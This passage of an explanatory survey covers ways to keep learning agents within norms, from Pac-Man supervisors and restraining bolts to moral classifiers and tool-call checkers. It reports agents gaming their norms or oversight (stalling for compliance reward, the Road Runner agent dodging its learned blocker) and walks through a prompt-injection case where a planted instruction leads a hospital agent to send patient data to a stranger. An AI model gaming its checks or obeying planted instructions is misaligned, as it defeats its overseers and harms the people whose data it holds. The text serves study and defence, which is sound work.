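| Vegan | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Vegan, and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and stay out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan norm cut the number of ghosts eaten by more than 97% and hardly changed the share of games won. In the remaining violations, Pac-Man had no compliant action. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this can happen only when scared ghosts block both ways out of a corridor or corner, or when one ghost traps Pac-Man in a dead end.

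The supervisor cannot prevent such traps by itself, because it checks only the next action. Forbidding the power pellets prevents the traps, since the ghosts then never become scared, but Pac-Man lost most of its games under that rule. The forbidden cells created new dead ends where ordinary ghosts could catch it. Its policy also kept ranking the blocked direction first, because it had never been trained with the rule. When the second-ranked action was to stop, Pac-Man stood still until the position changed or a ghost ate it.

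Another version of the norm had an exception that left Pac-Man free to eat any ghost for the rest of the game once it had eaten one. The agent broke this norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra rewards led the agent into more positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls the gaming of norms *norm avoidance*, and its tests include cases where the agent itself brings about the condition that cancels a norm.

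The supervisor can handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. They then took a recorded position in which every available action broke the vegan norm. Moving east or west now broke two norms and standing still broke one, so the supervisor recommended standing still.

### Can temporal logic express an obligation?

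The prover took about a millisecond per step on a laptop, but it has to run for as long as the agent does. A shield does its reasoning in advance and looks further ahead, so it would be useful to turn norms into the temporal-logic rules that shields enforce. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni investigated how far this is possible.

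The most direct approach would be to find a formula that means "p is obligatory". The obvious candidate, G(p), means "p is always true" and doesn't work because its negation has the wrong meaning. If G(not in cell 2) stood for "the robot must stay out of cell 2", its negation would have to stand for "the robot may enter cell 2". The negation actually means that the robot does enter cell 2 at some point.

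Neufeld and colleagues prove that every other candidate fails too. Let O(p|q) be the obligation "when q is true, p must be true", and suppose that some formula expresses it:

1. The formula is true of a history exactly when that history complies with O(p|q).
2. The formula's negation then has to express "p is not obligatory when q is true", which is a permission.
3. Nobody can violate a permission, so every history complies with it, and the negation is true of every history.
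4. If at least one history complies with O(p|q), both the formula and its negation are true of that history, which is impossible.

The proof assumes only that there is some obligation an agent can comply with. It works because complying with a norm is different from the norm being true. A robot that stays out of cell 2 complies with both a ban on entering it and a permission to enter it, although the two cannot both be in force.

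A shield, however, only needs a description of the histories that comply, not a formula that means "ought". Neufeld and colleagues call this description a *compliance specification*. For O(p|q), it is G(q → p), which means that whenever q is true, p is too. The designer can write exceptions into the condition, so that "stay out of the ward, except in an emergency" becomes "whenever there is no emergency, stay out of the ward".

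Finding all the exceptions by hand is tedious when there are many norms, so Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm to do it. The algorithm gives the theorem prover every possible combination of the labels that describe a state, such as "at a red light" or "carrying wood", with each combination treated as a set of facts. If the prover derives that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is true, the algorithm lists the combination as a bad state. The specification forbids every state on the list.

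The finished list reflects the exceptions, priorities and definitions because the prover has already applied them. If the norms mention only what the labels can describe, a history satisfies the specification if and only if it violates no norm. Ten labels give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million, but the algorithm has to run only once, before training.

Many norms are about actions, but state labels don't include actions. If a car must stop at a red light, the algorithm lists every red-light state as bad, because "stop" is never among the facts. If a driver may not drink, the algorithm lists no state as bad, because "driving" alone doesn't violate the norm. A second algorithm therefore adds each possible action to the facts. If the action makes a bad state compliant, the algorithm removes the state from the list and the specification requires the action there. If the action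 causes a violation in an otherwise compliant state, the specification forbids it there.

### The merchant who cannot leave home

Neufeld and colleagues tried their algorithms on a game in which a merchant crosses a forest, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the far side. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, negotiate by handing over all its goods, or try to escape, which always fails in this version.

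One environmentally friendly set of norms let the merchant collect wood only if it wasn't already carrying any. The best path under the resulting specification matched the path the supervisor produced. A stricter version, which also restricted cutting down trees, showed a weakness in the translation. The specification has to describe an action by its effect, so "cut down a tree" became "at a tree now, and at a piece of wood next". If loose wood were already lying in a neighbouring cell, the rule would also stop a merchant carrying wood from walking from the tree to that cell.

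A second set of norms, "avoid danger; if in danger, negotiate", made the merchant a pacifist. The algorithm can apply these norms with *full compliance*, which allows no violations, or *weak compliance*, which allows a violation if the merchant then fulfils the contrary-to-duty obligation that applies to it (here, to negotiate).

| Method | Rule for the merchant | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | never enter a dangerous area | cannot leave the area around its home |
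| Weak compliance | hand over all goods whenever in danger | goes through both dangerous areas |
| Normative supervisor | both norms, with the least bad action if none complies | enters danger only when it has to, and negotiates there |

Neither specification expresses what the norms were meant to achieve. Under full compliance, the merchant never enters danger, so the duty to negotiate never applies. Under weak compliance, the duty to avoid danger has no effect. Neufeld and colleagues prove that both results hold more generally, as long as no other norm depends on the ones involved. In Forrester's example, full compliance makes the duty to be gentle redundant, while weak compliance allows Smith to murder Jones if he does it gently.

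The experiment compared a supervisor running in the game with the best paths that each specification allowed, which Neufeld and colleagues chose by hand. They didn't run the specifications as shields because the software for computing shields was still under development. The experiment therefore doesn't show how an agent would have learned behind such a shield, but the proofs about full and weak compliance still hold.

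The specifications failed because a single formula can sort histories into only two groups, those that satisfy it and those that don't. The norm "avoid danger, and failing that, negotiate" ranks histories at three levels. The best avoid danger, the next best enter it but negotiate, and the worst enter it and fight. Permitted action sets can express the whole ranking if they include a fallback for when no action complies, as the supervisor's sets and the courier's nested rules do.

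### Punishing violations

A theorem prover can also check an agent's actions without blocking them. In Neufeld's method, the agent may take any action during training, but it receives a penalty if the prover finds that the action was forbidden. In a simplified Pac-Man game, agents trained this way learned not to eat ghosts, whatever the size of the penalty. The agent can learn to avoid situations where it would have to break a norm, but running a prover throughout training is slow.

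*Restraining bolts* avoid that drawback. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced them in 2019 and named them after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt gives the agent an extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a temporal-logic formula. An automaton tracks the relevant history, as in a shield.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) showed that rewarding compliance can teach an agent to waste time. A merchant agent satisfies the rule "if you are at a tree, do not cut it down" whenever it is somewhere else, so it earns the reward at almost every step, even if it does nothing useful.

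Their example uses a small map with one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. Extracting a resource earns 50 and selling one earns 100. The merchant has three options:

- obey the norm and sell only ore
- break the norm and sell both ore and wood
- stay with the bandits for 15 futile attempts to escape, earning the compliance reward each time, and then take a penalty of 50

With a discount factor of 0.9, the merchant prefers obeying the norm to breaking it only if the compliance reward is above 103.1. It prefers obeying to stalling only if the reward is below 60.0, so no reward meets both conditions.

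*Normative restraining bolts* penalise violations instead, so the merchant gets no reward for avoiding situations in which a norm applies. For O(p|q), the automaton deducts a penalty when q is true and p is false, then resets so that it can penalise later violations. An exception restores the deducted points. For example, the merchant loses 100 points for cutting down a tree but gets them back if it isn't carrying any wood.

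This method can handle the pacifist merchant because each norm has its own penalty. The penalty was 5 points for entering danger and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant negotiated in the dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the other dangerous area, even though the route through that one offered more resources. Without the reset, it would have entered both areas, because the penalty would have been the same for one violation as for two.

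The penalties don't reflect how important the norms are. Avoiding danger is the primary duty, but its penalty is 24 times smaller than the other, probably because the merchant loses much less by taking a detour than by giving up its goods. Neufeld and colleagues found both penalties by trial and error.

### Finding the right penalties

*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) replaces trial and error with an algorithm for setting the penalties for violating norms. The designer ranks the norms, and the method treats avoiding violations of each norm as a separate objective. It finds all the policies that are optimal for some combination of penalties, then calculates the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. The designer can later switch a norm off by setting its penalty to zero, without retraining the agent.

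Robohub describes a test in which the merchant had to avoid danger and reach the market by a deadline, with the deadline taking priority. The merchant entered one dangerous area because it would otherwise have been stuck at the start. It avoided the next one, although going through it would have been more profitable.

If the norms never conflict, meaning that every state has at least one action that is best for all of them, an agent that learns the best policy will minimise the violations of every norm at once. The theorem gives later violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.70 of a violation today, so the agent would choose those two over one now.

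The 2025 method doesn't scale well. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory to find the penalties for two norms in a small environment. They also object to ranking norms strictly, because a self-driving car that put avoiding collisions first would never leave a perfectly safe garage.

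Their 2026 method finds penalties by testing 100 combinations for each set of norms. It trains five agents with each combination and scores the results. Violations of important norms count more in the score, but a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight decline on a major one. For the vegan norm, the search produced a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the reward for eating a ghost.

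The final tests used a 5×18 Pac-Man maze and two neural-network learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. DQN estimates the value of each action. A "hungry" norm required Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reached 100. This norm overrode the conflicting vegan norm, so the ideal was to eat exactly one ghost per game. The figures are averages over 20 trained agents, each tested in 10,000 games.

| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that broke the hungry norm | Games won |
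|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | n/a | 84% |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | n/a | 85% |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | n/a | 93% |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | n/a | 89% |
| Vegan and hungry | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| Vegan and hungry | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |

PPO and DQN both learned the vegan norm well, but only PPO handled the conflict successfully. Neufeld and colleagues then added a contrary-to-duty obligation to miss a turn after eating a ghost. PPO agents broke it about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN agents never did.

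The agents in the table received a list of features, such as the positions of the ghosts. Agents that learned from screen images could follow the vegan norm or the hungry norm separately, but training failed when the two conflicted. All the agents relied on correct labels for events such as eating a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels would lead to undeserved or missing penalties.

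### Keeping a hard limit during learning

Makarova and Abbas enforce norms with a permitted action set instead of penalties. For each action, their algorithm computes the probability of satisfying the norm if the agent takes that action now and follows its current policy afterwards. An action is permitted only if this probability reaches a threshold. On the lunch robot's wet floor, for example, moving east from cell 5 has a 0.9 chance of leading to a delivery without waking the patient, so the move is permitted with a threshold of 0.85 but not with one of 0.95.

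This method looks further ahead than the supervisor, and Makarova and Abbas prove that every policy the algorithm passes through satisfies the constraint. But the algorithm requires the transition probabilities, and it can get stuck on inferior policies. Choosing some permitted actions at random helped it escape them, but even with the best setting for one six-state problem, it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. The method also doesn't yet deal with conflicts between norms, so it offers no solution for the merchant.

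*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, focuses on whether a norm applies. Its system, π-NoCCHIO, combines a learning agent with artificial advisers that represent different stakeholders and exchange arguments. An argument can defeat a norm, and a further argument can reinstate it. In the hospital, "the patient has stopped breathing" could defeat the ban on entering cell 2, and "a nurse is already there" could reinstate it. The system keeps the reasons that a mask leaves out. The thesis leaves formal guarantees to future work.

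### Do penalties give up the guarantee?

Unlike penalties, the supervisor prevents every violation that the agent could avoid at its next step, even if the agent is untrained, provided that the supervisor's facts and definitions are correct. An agent with a normative restraining bolt has to break norms to learn from the penalties, and may still break them after training. The 2025 theorem applies only to an agent that has found the best policy, and nobody can be sure that a neural network has.

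The penalised agents still broke the vegan norm less often than the supervised ones. Neufeld and colleagues report 0.005 to 0.009 violations per game for the penalised agents and 0.02 to 0.04 for the supervised ones, even though the supervised agents played in a larger maze where ghosts were easier to avoid. The penalised agents probably did better because they learned to stay away from traps, while the supervisor intervened only once Pac-Man was next to a ghost.

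Losing the guarantee matters more when the agent can follow the norm and still do its job. The water tank never has to overflow, so replacing its shield with a penalty would give up the guarantee for no good reason. The pacifist merchant cannot reach the market without entering danger, so the only way to guarantee that it never enters danger is to keep it at home.

After the pellet experiments, Neufeld and colleagues recommended combining the supervisor with a method that teaches the agent its task and its norms together. Pac-Man could first learn from penalties to avoid the traps, then play under the supervisor, which would block any remaining avoidable violations.

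## Can people teach a machine which actions to permit?

Neufeld and colleagues had to write out every norm for their agents and define which moves count as eating a ghost. Many values are hard to write down, although people often recognise a violation when they see one. A designer can therefore let people block an agent's actions, record how people themselves act, or collect their judgements of described actions. The designer then trains a model on this data and uses it to determine which actions to permit.

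### Blocking an agent by hand

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried the first approach on three Atari games. For about the first four hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and stopped any action about to cause what the team had defined as a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

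| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | losing a life on level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The team chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person overseeing the agent didn't need to look far ahead, whereas they would need to with the car near the cliff.

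Another agent received penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked its actions after the first few hours. It caused far fewer catastrophes than the agents without oversight, but it never stopped completely. In Pong, the reason was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old lessons as it learns from new experience. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. A penalised agent therefore has to cause an occasional catastrophe to relearn to avoid them.

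The Blocker failed in Road Runner because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of level 1 than by playing level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The team then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001.

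A learned blocker, unlike a safety shield, has no proof that it works with every agent. Its measured accuracy applies only to situations like those in its test data, and training can lead the agent into different ones. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe when the team connected it to an agent trained to seek them out, but it had a very simple rule to learn, which was to keep the agent out of one strip of the screen.

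Labour is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden strip, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days, so learning from a safer agent takes much longer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate is at least a year.

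More recent work aims to reduce how much people have to watch the machine. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for training real robots in which a learned agent decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if needed.

### Choosing a threshold

The Blocker scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold the designer sets. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks too much, and raising it until the agent can learn its task.

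Suppose the hospital trains a classifier on nurses' decisions about the courier and tests it on 1,000 proposed actions, 50 of them harmful. The results might look like this:

| Block if the score is above | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 1 | 475 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 stops four more harmful actions and blocks 370 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed harm is at least 92.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Choosing a threshold therefore requires the designer to put a number on how bad a harm is, which a handwritten mask avoids. The courier's reward still doesn't affect the threshold, so a pharmacy bonus cannot unblock an action. The hospital needs a better classifier to reduce both kinds of error at once.

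When harmful actions are rare, most blocks are false alarms. If only 5 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the same classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would block four or five of them and about 110 harmless ones, so roughly 24 out of 25 blocks would be mistakes.

The table also understates the danger of a missed action, because it counts each action only once. If one of the five missed actions is a high-reward shortcut, a courier that is still learning may start taking it on every trip, much as the Road Runner agent did with its corner.

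### Learning from what people avoid

Having a person block an agent's harmful actions produces useful examples only when the agent attempts one. Learning from human demonstrations avoids this problem. If the demonstrators never went somewhere that would have given them more reward, perhaps they regard it as forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a search for a permitted action set. They start from an MDP with a known reward and no prohibitions, and look for the combinations of state and action to remove. They assume that people usually, but not always, choose routes with a high return:

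probability of a route ∝ exp(return)

Suppose nurses carry lunch across the dry ward from cell 1 to cell 3, always by the detour through cells 4, 5 and 6. Four routes reach cell 3 without visiting any cell twice, and the other three all pass through cell 2. The direct route has a return of 7.1 and the rest about 3.85. If nothing were forbidden, a nurse would take the detour with probability

e^3.85 / (e^7.1 + 3e^3.85) ≈ 3.5%.

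Forbidding cell 2 gives a probability of 100%. Forbidding only the move east from cell 1 gives 50%, because a nurse could still enter cell 2 from cell 5. The best explanation therefore removes the most probability without ruling out anything the nurses did.

Many sets of bans explain the detour equally well. For example, banning cell 2 and every westward move also gives the detour a probability of 100%. A search over all possible sets of bans always ends up forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry prevent this by adding one simple ban at a time, starting with the most informative, and stopping when the next one would barely improve the fit.

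To test the method, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three cells as forbidden. A lower stopping threshold would have identified more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false bans. In a simulated grid, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left, because nobody heading for the goal would make that move anyway.

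Even when the algorithm finds the right cell, it doesn't find the reason the nurses avoid it. Their detour fits "never enter cell 2", "never enter a cell with a sleeping patient" and "keep away from beds". These rules have the same effect until the patient moves to cell 5. There may also be no ban, and the nurses may just dislike cell 2 enough to give up 3.25 points of return. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general problem that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Methods usually get around it by assuming that the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints. If the nurses take the detour to chat with a colleague in cell 5, that assumption leads the algorithm to infer a ban that doesn't exist.

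Better-chosen demonstrations can rule out some of the alternatives. For example, the hospital could watch the nurses on a night when the bed in cell 2 is empty. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this kind of choice by looking for the demonstrations that would reveal the most about the unknown constraint.

### Rules that people sometimes break

Scobee and Sastry's method works only if every demonstration obeys the rule. If one nurse runs through cell 2 in an emergency, the algorithm can no longer infer a ban on that cell. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) therefore learn a penalty for each feature of a move, such as its direction or the colour of the cell. Their algorithm raises a feature's penalty when people encounter that feature less often than the current model predicts,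 and lowers the penalty when they encounter it more often.

A designer who wants a permitted set has to convert these penalties into bans. Glazier and colleagues first turn each penalty into a probability that the feature is forbidden:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ))

σ measures how widely rewards vary in the environment. A penalty of zero gives a probability of 27%, a penalty of σ gives 50%, and a penalty of 2σ gives 73%. The designer then bans everything with a probability above a cut-off. On a 9×9 grid with known bans, a cut-off of 0.6 worked best. Cut-offs above 0.7 produced fewer false bans but missed so many real ones that the resulting behaviour matched the demonstrations less well. Converting a penalty into a ban also loses the method's advantage, because the ban on cell 2 would again apply in an emergency.

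Glazier and colleagues report false bans but not missed ones, because demonstrations contain no information about places that no reasonable route goes near. That is a sensible way to score the algorithm, but missed bans could be a serious problem for a robot with a different task. The nurses' lunch deliveries could never show that the robot should stay out of the operating theatre. The penalties the algorithm learns can transfer to a new setting if they apply to features and not positions. On 50 new grids with a different layout, agents that started with penalties from an old grid learned faster and earned more reward than those that started from scratch.

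### Constraints without unsafe data

These methods need a model of the environment. Others learn without one, but they usually explore by trial and error or use recordings of behaviour that may have been unsafe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its method uses these to learn how a robot moves, then simulates small changes to the demonstrator's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, the method trains a neural network to treat the resulting path as forbidden.

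They prove that such a path must break a rule somewhere if the demonstrator behaves optimally and the predictions are exact. But real demonstrators overlook things. A nurse who has never noticed a shortcut, for example, would teach the robot that the shortcut is forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the learned forbidden regions matched the true ones in four simulated mazes. The area the two shared, divided by the total area they covered, averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe data. Robots that planned their routes with the learned regions spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. Steering caused some of the remaining violations, since even a planner with the true map cut across forbidden corners on up to 6% of steps. In five harder tasks with simulated walking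 and running robots, violations fell by 35% to 97% but never reached zero.

### A conscience for text adventures

Blocking and demonstrations would not easily cover every form of theft, cruelty and deception. Language models have learned about these from text, so a designer can ask one to judge a described action.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, built a test for this from 25 text adventure games of the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "take watch". Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling morally relevant events as good or bad, for the player or for others, with a severity from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. The games often reward immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in walkthroughs by expert players.

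The agent in their experiments uses one language model to suggest commands and reinforcement learning to estimate the value Q of each. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, reads the command as a sentence and returns an immorality score f. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the agent subtracts 10 from the command's value:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise.

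Suppose the agent finds its boss murdered and values taking the boss's watch at 4 and calling the police at 1. If the classifier flags the theft, its value drops by 10 to −6, and the agent calls the police. Like any fixed penalty, this one can be outweighed. The agent would still choose a flagged action if it valued that action over 10 more than every permitted alternative, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider the penalty large enough in practice.

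| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral filter | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Deduction in proportion to the score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Fixed deduction above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Fixed deduction with the correct labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The fixed deduction cut immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the cut as 64%, which doesn't match its own figures. Immorality almost disappeared when the correct labels replaced the classifier, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes. The classifier was only 63.4% accurate on a hard set of moral questions. It also had no information about the situation, so "I take knife" would get the same score in a kitchen as in a fight. None of the agents completed even 4% of the games on average, so their behaviour in the later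 stages is largely untested.

The choice of classifier also affects which harms get through. When the team used a model trained to rate how pleasant a situation is, total immorality rose to 2.44, but the score for the most severe actions fell from 0.054 to 0.040.

### Leaving harmful actions off the list

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues moved the moral judgement earlier, into the model that suggests commands. Their agent, GALAD, chooses only from those suggestions, so a command that is never suggested is in effect outside its permitted set.

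To train the suggestion model, they collected commands from recorded playthroughs of other games. A much larger model called Delphi, trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, estimated how likely each command was to be bad in its context. The suggestion model then learned to imitate the commands, with each example weighted by

1 − P(bad).

A command that Delphi rates 90% likely to be bad counts for a tenth as much as one it rates harmless. The suggestion model therefore proposes such commands less often, but it could still propose one. Delphi has about 100 times as many parameters as the suggestion model, so using it only during this preparation also saves a lot of computation.

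The table compares GALAD with agents that use Hendrycks and colleagues' deduction. The harm scores here don't account for severity, so they can't be compared with those in the previous table.

| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed | Harm per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral filter | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Fixed deduction | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| Fixed deduction, more training data | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
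| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD improved task performance by 4% and reduced harmful behaviour by 25%. The 4% is the rise from 3.62 to 3.76, and the 25% is the fall in harm per 1% completed, from 0.44 to 0.33. The two percentages compare GALAD with different competing methods. GALAD's total harm was 15% lower than that of the best of these methods.

Adding a deduction to GALAD raised harm slightly, to 1.33, and lowered completion to 3.54%. Ammanabrolu and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when it doesn't have to balance reward against morality during training. They also trained a version to prefer bad commands. It completed less of the games than GALAD did, so success did not simply depend on harmful behaviour.

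Both kinds of filter judge one action at a time. *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusing a minor wrong can leave an agent with only worse choices later, much as a one-step mask lets the car drive too close to the cliff. Its agent learns to predict how much immorality will follow from each action. A multiplier on that prediction rises when the expected total is above a cap and falls when it is below. The agent can then commit a small wrong to avoid a larger one, but the method no longer bans any action outright.

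### Filtering an agent that has finished training

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026) add the moral filter only when the agent is in use, so nobody has to retrain it. They use MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with labels for harms such as killing, deception and power-seeking, and test on ten of the games. A separate classifier for each harm reads the scene as well as the proposed action. The system then mixes two sets of probabilities:

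π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

If the agent would kill a character with probability 0.9 and the classifier's distribution gives that action 0.1, then α = 0.5 results in a probability of 0.5. The filter makes the killing less likely but leaves it in the permitted set.

Points in the table are percentages of those available, and violations are scaled so that a randomly acting agent scores 100. In the filtered rows, each agent's filter targets one harm. The last two columns in those rows are for the agents whose filters target killing and deception respectively, while the points and total violations are averages over agents with different targets.

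| Agent | Points | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward only | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
| The same, filtered with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| The same, filtered with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Moral deduction during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |

The filter is good at reducing the harm it targets, but it also lowers the agent's score. At α = 1, the agent earns no more points than one that acts at random. The agent trained with a point deduction for immoral actions kept nearly all its points and committed only slightly more violations in total than the filtered agents. The advantage of filtering after training is therefore that an operator can choose which harm to reduce, and by how much, without hours of training for each game.

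Reducing one harm can also increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the filter in reverse, to raise violations in an agent that had learned to avoid them, so whoever controls the settings can undo the earlier training.

The classifiers had an average accuracy of 88.8%. They detected 89.6% of harmful actions and misclassified about one in ten as harmless. This detection rate is close to the middle row of the hospital's threshold table.

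### Whose judgements does the machine learn?

Even a classifier that matched its labels perfectly would reproduce the judgements of the people who wrote them. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowd workers 210 scenes from the Jiminy Cricket games, with the preceding events for context. The workers agreed with the original labels on whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. Two workers judging the same scene agreed on good or bad 83% of the time.

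Some of the disagreement arises because the original labels mark an action as bad if it has a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might justify it. Breaking into a house is therefore always labelled bad, but workers who had read the preceding events could take the circumstances into account. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data lean heavily towards Western norms. Hendrycks and colleagues strongly discourage using their labels in deployed systems.

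A written rule such as "never enter cell 2" can be just as partial, but people can read it and object to it. In a learned set, the judgements are spread over thousands of examples and a network's weights, where a patient or nurse would struggle to find them. Cleaning the data can hide them further. Mujtaba and colleagues discarded examples on which their annotators had not reached a consensus, a common way to get clearer labels. The classifiers were therefore not trained on disputed cases, but they still score them.

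## How are permitted actions defined for language-model agents?

In the text adventures, a language model suggested commands and a classifier scored them. A language-model agent writes its own actions as text, and other software carries them out. Its *tools* are functions such as "read this file" or "send this email". A *tool call* consists of a tool's name and a value for each of the tool's arguments, such as the recipient and message of an email.

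A designer can restrict a language-model agent's tokens, tool calls or plans. A *token* is a word or part of a word, which the model picks from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. A plan is a sequence of tool calls. The token "yes" is harmless in itself, but as an answer it could release a payment.

### What a token mask can enforce

A token mask applies the softmax masking described earlier to every token that would break a required format. If the format is a single "yes" or "no", the model cannot produce anything else. For longer formats, the mask permits a token only if the text can still be completed in that format after adding it, much as the tank's shield permits only actions that leave a safe way to continue.

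The mask guarantees that an answer has the permitted form, but the answer may still be false. *Trident* (2026) uses masking against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. One model reads the outside text but has no tools. A second model plans the agent's actions without reading that text, and learns about it partly through questions with a fixed set of answers. The planted instructions therefore never reach the planner, but it can still receive a false "yes".

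The system can limit the damage an attacker can do by counting the bits the attacker could control. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so an attacker who controls three such answers can choose among at most 2³ = 8 courses of action. The limit is loose in practice, because the median run in the main test used at least 19 bits, which allows more than 500,000 courses of action. An attacker who controls even one bit can cause harm if that bit selects a harmful action that the rules permit.

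Masking particular words would not stop an agent from conveying the same meaning in other words. If a hospital blocked the word "diagnosis", its agent could still write down what each patient is being treated for.

### One email through a checker

Tool calls are easier to check than free text because details such as the recipient and the message are in separate, labelled fields. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each call against rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments.

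Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant to read a notice from an outside caterer and email the caterer the number of lunches for tomorrow. The policy has three rules:

- allow read_notice when sender = caterer
- allow read_patient_list
- allow send_email when recipient = caterer

Somebody has planted an instruction in the notice to send the patient list to a stranger, and the agent obeys it. The checker handles the proposed email as follows:

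1. It collects the rules about send_email.
2. It tries any "forbid" rules first, and finds none.
3. It puts the actual recipient into the "allow" rule. The stranger is not the caterer, so the condition is false.
4. No rule allows the call, so the checker blocks it and returns an error message with the reason and the nurse's original request.

The agent can then email the lunch count to the caterer. No language model takes part in the check, so persuasive wording in the notice cannot change the result.

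The same policy would let the agent send the caterer every patient's diagnosis, because it sets no condition on the message. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) deal with this by recording which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of their rules blocks a message if it goes to an outside recipient and depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. In the hospital, the notice is untrusted and the patient list is sensitive. The agent has read both, so the checker blocks its email to the caterer.

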